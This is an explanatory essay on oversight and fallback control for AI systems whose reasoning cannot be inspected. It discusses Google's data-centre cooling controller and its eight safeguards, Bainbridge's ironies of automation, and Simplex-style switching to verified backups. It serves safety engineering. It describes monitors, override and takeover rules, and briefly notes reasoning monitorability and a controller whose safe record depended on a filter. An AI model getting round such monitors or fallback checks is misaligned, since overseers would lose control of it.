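# Oversight and Fallback Control for AI Systems That Coordinate Decisions and Whose Reasoning Cannot Be Inspected

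## Delegating coordination to a system whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. Fallback control means that a simpler machine, a set of fixed rules or a group of people takes over when the AI system stops doing its work. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and factories were dealing with both problems decades before machine learning was used in control rooms. The problems get harder when the AI system is a coordinator, which assigns, schedules or plans the actions of several machines, software agents or people. A coordinator's operator is the person responsible for it while it runs.

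Amazon already uses AI to coordinate warehouse robots on a large scale. In July 2025, the company announced its millionth warehouse robot and DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates robot traffic across more than 300 facilities. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says the model coordinates thousands of drive units, the wheeled robots that carry goods across the floor. Francis (2025) reported in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* that Amazon expected a 10 percent gain in travel efficiency.

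A supervisor in a warehouse of this kind might have a screen that shows every robot and every route, and see forty robots heading for the same corner of the building. They might be going there because a truck leaves from that corner in ten minutes, or because a faulty sensor has marked the other aisles as blocked. The routes would look the same in both cases, and the supervisor could not read the system's reasoning to find out which was true.

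### Why a plan is harder to check than a decision

A coordinating system's error reaches everyone who follows its plan, whereas a doctor who gets a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic program has only that one error to deal with. The coordinator's error also compounds. In a plan for a group of robots, for example, each robot's route assumes that the others will be where the plan puts them.

Checking the plan piece by piece has limited value, because each piece can look sensible while the whole is wrong. Suppose forty robots have to cross a warehouse by one of two aisles. The wide aisle always takes 60 seconds. The narrow aisle takes 30 seconds plus one second for every robot in it. If the plan sends 30 robots down the narrow aisle and 10 down the wide one, every trip takes 60 seconds. A supervisor who tests any single route finds nothing to improve, because a robot that moves from the narrow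 aisle to the wide one still needs 60 seconds, and a robot that moves the other way needs 61. But if only 15 robots take the narrow aisle, they need 45 seconds each while the other 25 still need 60, and the average drops to about 54. The original plan wastes roughly 9 percent of the fleet's travel time.

Staffing also limits oversight. Oversight capacity is the number of decisions that the available people can review properly in a given time. If a coordinator changes 1,200 routes an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, the warehouse needs 40 full-time reviewers, and all 40 could still miss the problem with the two aisles.

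Supervisors also have a strong reason to hesitate before switching off a coordinator, because the service stops with it, even if their suspicion turns out to be wrong. A bank clerk who switches off a credit-scoring program can still read the application, but a supervisor who switches off a system that coordinates robots is left with a building full of stationary robots and no list of where they were going.

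### Three sources of opacity, and what an explanation can cure

Opaque reasoning is internal processing that the operator cannot follow well enough to check why the system decided as it did. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists the three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model.

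Opacity caused by concealment is the easiest to fix, because someone already has the explanation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes a similar case called "shallow opacity", where a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, even though the bank could find out the reasons. The operator of a coordinating system is in the same position as that customer when the supplier treats the design as a trade secret. A contract or a law can require the supplier to disclose it.

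Explanation also solves the problem when the operator lacks expertise, at least if someone pitches it at the right level. The operator has access to the reasons but can't understand them. Training helps, and so does having an engineer on the shift.

Opacity is hardest to address when it comes from a system's scale and form, because nobody has an explanation to disclose. A neural network is a very long calculation whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer, and no single setting amounts to a reason. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts every system based on neural networks, including language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. Researchers in explainable AI have built tools to address this, but *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that most of them supply a rationale after the fact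 without reconstructing how the model reached its output. Different tools can also attribute the same output to different inputs. The paper also describes a trade-off in which explanations simple enough for people to follow often hide the mechanism, while accurate ones are more than people can take in.

An operator rarely needs an account of the system's whole calculation. To find out whether a plan depends on one doubtful sensor, for example, the operator can change the sensor's reading and see whether the plan changes. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues more broadly that the ethical side of the black-box problem can be addressed before the technical side is solved. How far this argument applies to coordination is doubtful. A clinician can compare an explanation of one diagnosis with one scan, but even a correct explanation of one robot's route does not solve the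 two-aisle problem.

Language models are a more complicated case because many write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability, a more modest and practical property, is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from its written reasoning and actions. The reasoning might omit half of what went on inside the model and still mention the forbidden shortcut a reviewer is looking for.

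Human dispatchers' reasoning cannot be inspected either, yet companies have long put them in charge of fleets. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but considers the exchange a bad one because people can question, appeal and eventually overturn a human judgment. Those remedies cannot keep up with a system that makes millions of decisions a day. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models will displace steps in administration and production that people could survey, and that firms will then redesign the whole process around the models. That redesign would also remove the step at which someone used to notice mistakes.

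### Oversight without control, override without fallback

Oversight is watching and reviewing a system, with or without stepping in, while control is the ability to change or stop what the system does in time to matter. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws this distinction partly from research on company boards, which quotes an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In its account, control operates before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight mostly finds failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent a failure only when combined with some control.

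A person can have oversight of the coordinator without control over it, like a regional manager who reads each morning what it did overnight. Someone can also have crude control without oversight, like a visitor who happens to be standing next to the emergency stop.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight differently, requiring people both to monitor a system and to intervene in it. "Human oversight" may therefore include a power to act in one document and not in another, which matters a good deal when a law such as the EU AI Act requires it. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that effective overseers need access to the relevant facts, causal power over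 the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Oversight fails mainly because overseers lack information or the power to act, since good intentions are presumably common enough. Manheim and Homewood give examples of both problems. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to fix its limits in advance. When a language model changes the code of a complex system, often even the system's developers do not understand what the change will do, and watching it happen adds little. A common response is to have a "human in the loop" approve each output. If that person simply approves a result the computer has already settled, the approval only makes an automated process look supervised.

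An override is a person's power to cancel or replace a system's decision. A fallback is whatever does the work once the AI system no longer does it. The supervisor in the warehouse may have full authority to cancel the plan for all forty robots and still have nothing to put in its place. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes between whether a person can stop the machine and whether the organisation can still do its essential work afterwards. If operators have stopped practising the task and other channels of information are gone, switching off the AI system may leave people without something they depend on.

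The piece proposes that organisations work out a "Minimum Decision Capability", the smallest set of people, information, communications and procedures that can still make essential decisions safely, and rehearse with it. It also proposes withdrawing an AI system's authority in steps as doubts grow, so that the system first loses the power to execute decisions, then only advises, and finally passes on raw information without interpreting it. Its example is an imaginary power network, so the design has no track record. Its merit is that it provides intermediate steps between full authority and switching the system off.

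Degraded operation is continued service at lower capacity or quality with the fallback in charge. A switching rule determines when control passes from the AI system to the fallback and when it passes back. A common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables both the AI system and the fallback, can make even a good switching rule useless. For example, if the AI system and the supervisors' handheld terminals share a wireless network, a router failure disables both.

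Trust and reliance also differ. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it. A dispatcher who has no faith in the day's plan but no time to draw up another relies on the system without trusting it. A dispatcher who thinks highly of the system but plans by hand because company rules require it trusts the system without relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject what it can do. They observe that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical, so trust matters most when the system is opaque. Trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is at the task, then takes the place of understanding.

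### Bainbridge's argument about human backups

The usual fallback is a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for the machines that have replaced them. She was writing about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

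Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again, and will then also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

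Operators' knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build, so manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time. And since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average then.

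Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account than they can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgment of its decisions should be trusted.

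Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely that they get no practice on the job.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no new experiment. It relies on other people's studies and some anecdotes, including one about a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Its evidence is also mixed. In one study, pilots reported planning more when an autopilot was flying during an aircraft emergency, perhaps because it left them free to think. Bainbridge also grants that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. The argument is therefore strongest for a very reliable system whose operators do little except watch it, which is also the kind of system a buyer of a coordinator hopes to get.

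She suggested several remedies. Operators can run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. If shutting down costs little, the plant should do so automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

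One of her remedies cannot be applied to an opaque coordinator. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The computers she described followed written rules, but too quickly for their operators to keep up. A neural network has no such rules to check, so slowing it down would give the operator more time to examine the plan without making the reasons for it any clearer.

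### Four questions for any coordinator

Anyone who hands coordination to such a system needs answers to four questions, preferably before the first emergency.

1. What can the operator see? A display of the plan is not a display of the reasons for it, and neither is much use if it covers more decisions than the staff can review.
2. What can the operator change or stop? This includes how quickly, since a power that takes effect after the harm is not control.
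3. What takes over? The answer might be a simpler controller, fixed rules or people. If it is people, it matters when they last did the job.
4. How much of the work can the replacement carry? If staff on foot can fill a tenth of a warehouse's orders, somebody has to decide in advance which tenth, and for how many hours they can keep it up.

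## Google's AI controller for data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. In a data centre, chillers and cooling towers make cold water, pumps move it to the server halls, and air-handling units use it to cool the air around the servers. The settings of these machines affect one another. For example, colder water from the towers takes more fan power but lets the chillers work less. The AI system therefore coordinates the whole plant, using neural networks whose reasoning the operators cannot follow. When it stops, the plant goes back to running on ordinary rules.

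### From advice to direct control

Google's earlier system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the building would use power. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out advice that would push the plant past its limits. After a test on a live data centre, Google reported a 40 percent cut in the energy used for cooling. This reduced the building's overhead, roughly the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, by 15 percent.

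Human operators checked the advice and carried it out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the operators learned from it, for instance that it helps to spread the cooling load over more machines. But following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Google responded by letting the system act without human approval of each action, to reduce the workload. Gamble and Gao report no test of how many errors the operators' checks had been catching.

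### One five-minute cycle

The controller runs in Google's cloud and takes a snapshot of the cooling system from its sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards combinations that would break a safety limit and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The cloud software checks this choice against the data-centre operators' list of limits, then sends the instructions to the site. The local control system checks them against its own limits and carries them out.

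*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes the selection step in more detail for BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind and Google built with the building-controls company Trane. The paper describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 combinations of settings in each cycle. Ten neural networks make each prediction separately, and BCOOLER uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. It keeps a combination only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation stays within the limit.

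Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the ten networks predict 44°F on average. If their standard deviation is 0.5°F, the combination passes, because 44.5°F is below the limit. If the standard deviation is 1.5°F, the controller rejects the combination, because 45.5°F is above the limit. BCOOLER applies a similar penalty to uncertain energy savings. In 5 percent of cycles, BCOOLER instead tries a promising option that the networks disagree about, to collect new data.

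BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the measured results of actions. It is less clear whether Google's original controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example, for lack of a public primary source that settles the question.

### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which limit what the AI system may do. Uncertainty estimation removes actions in which the controller has low confidence, and two-layer verification checks each instruction in the cloud and again on site. Both checks examine the instruction itself, so they work just as well when nobody can explain why the networks produced it.

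Two safeguards detect problems. Continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety constraints while the AI system is in charge, and a constant communication link connects the cloud software to the physical plant. Gamble and Gao don't explain the link's purpose further, but the site needs to know if it loses contact with a remote controller.

The other four safeguards concern the takeover:

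- Automatic failover puts the plant into a neutral state if the AI system violates a constraint.
- Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during the handover.
- The rules and heuristics that ran the plant before remain available as the backup.
- Human override is always possible and supersedes anything the AI system does.

Smooth transfer matters partly because large changes in settings may degrade the hardware over time. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a separate Google controller for fans and water valves on the server floor. They capped how far each setting could move in one step to limit this wear.

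These safeguards would probably miss a plan that stays within every limit but wastes electricity, like the plan that sends too many robots down the narrow aisle. That gap is tolerable in a cooling plant because the waste only costs money and somebody can find it later in the energy figures.

### The cost of a narrower operating range

Google says that the direct controller improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by around 30 percent nine months later. It measured efficiency by the electricity used per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. Google's figures compare the plant with its own past performance, so changes in equipment or server load could account for part of the gain.

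Google also deliberately gave up some savings by confining the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant could physically handle. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't say how much savings was lost. The loss can't be calculated from the 40 percent figure from 2016 and the 30 percent figure from 2018, because they use different measures.

Limiting the range is a good safety measure for an opaque system because it works even if nobody understands the networks. It also keeps the plant near the conditions the networks were trained on, where their predictions are more likely to be accurate. But a narrow range limits what the system can learn. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of records from the old controllers, and another on three hours of data collected while the software varied fans and valves at random within a safe range.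 The second model ran the floor about 7 percent more cheaply when temperatures and pressures were close to target. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the first model could learn little from their records about the effects of a change.

Luo and colleagues also found that networks trained on the old controller's records often predicted the same outcome whatever action the engineers fed in. The team eventually trained on BCOOLER's own data alone, although it had about ten times as much from the old controller. An operator who always keeps the system within a narrow range therefore has little evidence about what it would do outside that range, which makes widening it later riskier. When there are no past records, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually.

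### Why the old rules can take over

Fallback is easy here mainly because the old rules can still run the cooling on their own. In the plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations controls the cooling by default, and BCOOLER only recommends targets for the equipment. If BCOOLER stops, the program sets the targets itself. The plant then uses more electricity but still cools the building. An operator who only vaguely suspects a problem can therefore switch the AI system off without much hesitation, unlike the supervisor of a robot warehouse.

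It also helps that temperatures change slowly, because this usually leaves some time after a bad instruction for an alarm and a handover before the servers overheat. Lazic and colleagues note that temperatures along the server racks respond to the controls more slowly than the air leaving the cooling units. BCOOLER acts every five minutes and looks only 15 minutes ahead for most decisions.

Engineers can also write down what counts as safe, but this took Luo and colleagues far more work than it might seem. Their controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that following the old rules also broke them. The engineers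 fixed these problems one at a time with Trane during the trials.

At these sites, control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand to bring it back. Leaving AI control was easier than returning to it, which gave people a chance to find the cause first. The arrangement lacked the formal guarantee of safe switching that the Simplex architecture aims for.

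Bainbridge's objection to human backups is weaker here because the backup is a program, which doesn't get out of practice. People still have to maintain it and notice when it no longer suits the plant. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), from Uptime Institute, a firm that inspects and rates data centres, raises concerns about how AI tools will affect staff performance. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 40 percent of operators named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from a year earlier.

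Sensors are the weak point in this arrangement. At one of the Trane sites, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at exactly 45°F by the master sensor. An operator who saw a 47°F target and a 45°F limit would have had good reason to step in, but doing so would have been a mistake. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same target could produce water above the limit until the networks adjusted. A fault in the master sensor would be worse because it could cause errors in the AI system, the monitoring and the old rules at the same time, which would be a common-mode failure. Gamble and Gao don't say whether Google's on-site checks use separate sensors.

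### What Google did not publish

The 2018 account omits how often the automatic failover happened, how often operators used the override, and how many of those interventions were necessary. It also leaves out the definition of the neutral state, the names of the sites, and whether staff rehearsed the handover. Evans and Gao had promised a publication on how the system worked, and two years later the trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

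The most important missing figure is how often the plant switched to the old rules. Fifty switches without trouble would be strong evidence that the fallback works, but if there were none, the eight safeguards would be a sensible design that had not been tested in practice. Google's statement that the system was operating "safely and dependably" is compatible with either case.

### Later cooling controllers

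Luo and colleagues ran a fairer comparison than Google's. They alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for three months at each of two sites, excluded the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and load. BCOOLER saved about 9 percent on a university campus and 13 percent in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the gain over an average plant might be larger. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little to optimise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the work as two field experiments, which falls short of a broad, lasting rollout.

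Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The site's operator first let the AI control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, the team reported savings of 14 to 21 percent and no safety violations. The 21 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it compares a 24-hour run in November with a few hours under the old controllers in May. Global Data Solutions, a data-centre company, helped fund the paper, and its staff co-wrote it.

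The same team compared several methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Two of the competing learning methods used less energy but did poorly at staying within temperature limits, which is a good reason to have limits that don't depend on what the controller has learned.

Independent evidence is hard to find because all the savings figures so far come from the companies that built the controllers or from researchers working with industry partners. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Some projects are still at an early stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a proof of concept due to start in July 2026. *LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulated test environment for liquid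 cooling, sets out a cautious route to live control. After tests in simulation and on a physical rig, the AI system would run in "shadow mode", logging its decisions without carrying them out, and then control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

Data-centre operators are cautious too. In an Uptime Institute survey of more than 600 operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, one in three said they would trust AI to control equipment, and only 14 percent would trust it to change equipment configurations. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that trust was still highest for lower-risk uses such as analysing sensor data.

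Newer data centres may also lose the advantage of temperatures that change slowly. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI cooling control, says in a press release that thousands of AI chips working together can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers for liquid cooling respond only after the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late, so operators keep the coolant colder than necessary as a buffer. Phaidra's controller monitors the chips' power use instead, and the company says it responds in under 10 seconds and cuts temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, is extending it across its liquid-cooled fleet.

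Phaidra's next step is to let operators run warmer water, since the AI system now handles the spikes. Warmer water saves energy but uses up the buffer that the old controllers relied on. If the AI system then failed during a sudden rise in load, the old controllers would take over with warmer water and the same delay of several minutes, and the chips would probably have to slow down to avoid overheating. An operator who wants to keep the old controllers as a working fallback would have to keep the water cool enough for them to manage alone, and accept smaller energy savings.

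## Switching control to a backup: the Simplex architecture

The cooling plants went back to their old rules after the AI system broke a limit, which is early enough when temperatures drift over several minutes. A vehicle's backup has to take over while braking can still prevent a collision, so engineers need a way to work out the last safe moment for a handover. The Simplex architecture provides one. It was developed in the 1990s to let engineers test new and complicated controllers on safety-critical machines, and researchers now build it around neural networks.

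A Simplex system has three parts. The high-performance controller runs the system most of the time. It can be a neural network, and engineers don't have to prove anything about it. The backup is a simpler controller that engineers have shown to be safe if it takes over within a known range of situations. The decision module monitors the system and passes control to the backup before the system leaves that range.

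The safety argument therefore rests on the backup, the decision module and a model of how the machine moves. It holds whether the main controller's commands are good, mistaken or random, so nobody needs to understand how they were produced. The proof doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every update, which is a large advantage when that controller is a neural network that its developers keep retraining. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider family of such methods, called runtime assurance, which check a controller's commands during operation and replace or change the unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

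### Safe states and recoverable states

A state is safe if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup could take over now and keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is safe, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

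Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop if the backup can brake at 5 m/s², and 20 metres if it can brake at only 2.5 m/s². A weak backup therefore restricts the AI system, because the decision module has to switch to the backup sooner.

The switching rule follows from this definition. The AI system may stay in charge only if the backup can still keep the controlled system safe after any commands the AI might issue before the next check.

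### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle at speed v. It can accelerate at a and brake at b, and the decision module checks it every T seconds. The worst thing the AI system can do between two checks is accelerate as hard as possible. The vehicle then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which the backup needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The AI system may keep control only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

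vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the three terms are 5, 0.25 and 12.1 metres, for a total of 17.35 metres. Immediate braking would take only 10 metres. The other 7.35 metres are needed because the vehicle could accelerate at its maximum rate for the half-second between checks. The vehicle needs 11.4 metres with a check every 0.1 seconds, 25.4 metres with a check every second, and 43.6 metres with a check every two seconds. A decision module that checks infrequently therefore has to take control from the AI system much earlier, even if the AI system was about to brake anyway.

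The rule can be less strict if the decision module checks the command before carrying it out. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that simulates the proposed command for one step and checks whether the resulting state is recoverable. If the AI system proposes to hold its speed, the vehicle needs only 15 metres, so at a distance of 16 metres this version would leave the AI system in control, whereas the stricter rule would switch to the backup.

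### Auto GCAS: a pilot in place of the AI system

The US Air Force installed a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighter jets in autumn 2014. When Auto GCAS detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A cockpit warning to pull up went off, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

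The instructor had oversight without control, since he saw exactly what was wrong but could only shout. Auto GCAS could take over without determining why the jet was diving. But fighter pilots sometimes dive on purpose, so Hobbs and colleagues count freedom from nuisance interventions among the properties a good system should have. One rescue shows that the takeover can work in flight, but it is little evidence of how often the system interrupts a pilot who had the dive under control.

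### Checking the backup's plans during operation

The original Simplex design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. That's easy for a vehicle that only has to brake, but there is no general method for complicated systems such as a group of aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the requirement. In their design the backup is a planner that may itself be wrong, and the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. Every cycle has five steps:

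1. The AI system proposes one command.
2. The backup planner builds a plan that starts with this command and ends with something the system can keep doing forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If it is safe at every step, including the endless last one, the module stores it in place of the old plan.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
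5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

Suppose the same vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 18 metres from the obstacle. The AI system proposes to accelerate, and the backup planner turns this into "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a stop". The plan needs 17.35 metres, so the decision module accepts it. Half a second later the vehicle is 12.75 metres away and moving at 11 m/s. The AI system proposes to accelerate again. Accelerating for another half second and then braking to a stop would take 20.15 metres, so the module rejects the new plan. The vehicle follows the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops after 12.1 metres, 65 centimetres from the obstacle.

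Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the AI system and the backup planner output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and its decision module never accepts an unsafe one. Under these conditions, the module only ever replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so the system always has one available. The module can reject every unsafe plan only if its model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate. The design therefore requires proof that the decision module is correct, rather than proof that the backup planner is.

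A decision module that rejects every plan would also satisfy the theorem, and the system would then follow its first plan forever. Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the AI system stays in charge when each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real planners and decision modules fall short of these conditions, so the backup will sometimes overrule a safe command.

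### Robots and F-16s in simulation

Mehmood and colleagues first tried the design on simulated robots that started in a circle and each had to reach the opposite side. One central program planned all their movements, and another made the backup plans. The team deliberately weakened both by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the backup planner produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and followed the previous plan, which kept the robots apart. In a harder test with twelve robots, the module overrode the main program ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

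These checks cover the whole group's plan, so they find conflicts that don't appear in any single robot's path. They are also fast. Checking a plan for seven robots took about two milliseconds on a laptop, even when the check allowed for small random disturbances to every robot.

The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s flying towards each other from the edge of a circle. The main controller sent each aircraft straight across the circle. The backup planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system stored its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and the networks are a compressed, imperfect copy of that table. They were built for two aircraft, so the team had each F-16 run them separately against each of the others. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold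 for a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft much farther apart by sending them on long detours that the safety rule didn't require, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly almost straight. Fifteen aircraft ended up flying in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In tests with seven aircraft, there were no collisions at limits of 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet. Changing the limit meant changing one number, whereas the original system would have needed new calculations and retrained networks.

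It is less clear whether the F-16 version could run in a real cockpit. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a laptop simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds to simulate the next 60 seconds. The system has to choose a new command every two seconds. Running the simulations in parallel would cut the time to about one second. A late check isn't dangerous, because the stored plan continues, but if the checks were always late, the AI system would never control the aircraft.

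### Returning control to the AI system

In the early Simplex designs, the backup kept control until a person switched the main controller on again. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" systems, which stay with the backup until they meet a set release condition, from "unlatched" ones, which return control to the main controller as soon as the system is back in a safe region. Unlatched systems can switch back and forth repeatedly, which wastes time and can make a machine unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

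The condition for returning control should therefore be stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues propose two such conditions. The first returns control only if a simulation of the AI system for some time ahead doesn't trigger the switching rule again. The second, which is simpler, returns control only once the system is well clear of the switching boundary. With the settings they used for a small simulated rover, the backup takes over when the rover, moving at full speed, would come within 0.41 metres of the nearest obstacle, and the AI system gets control back at 0.81 metres.

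Phan and colleagues also retrain the AI system while the backup is in control. The AI system keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out. A simulation shows what each command would have done, and training penalises the ones that would have been unrecoverable. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs from random starting points. They then tested the AI system without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs that triggered the switching rule from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, however, the rover ran out of time more often than at the start. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, which makes the result less impressive.

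Another of their experiments shows a risk of training an AI system behind a safety filter. They trained controllers to balance a pole. In one version, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the controller learned only from the replacement. When tested without the filter, these controllers issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Controllers that had been penalized for their own bad commands did so in none. A system whose mistakes have always been corrected may never learn to avoid them, in which case its good record would be due to the filter.

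### What cautious switching costs

A backup that takes over too early slows the whole system, and the loss can cancel the benefit of the AI system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path on a two-metre pavement. Its main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its backup was a simple steering method limited to 0.5 m/s.

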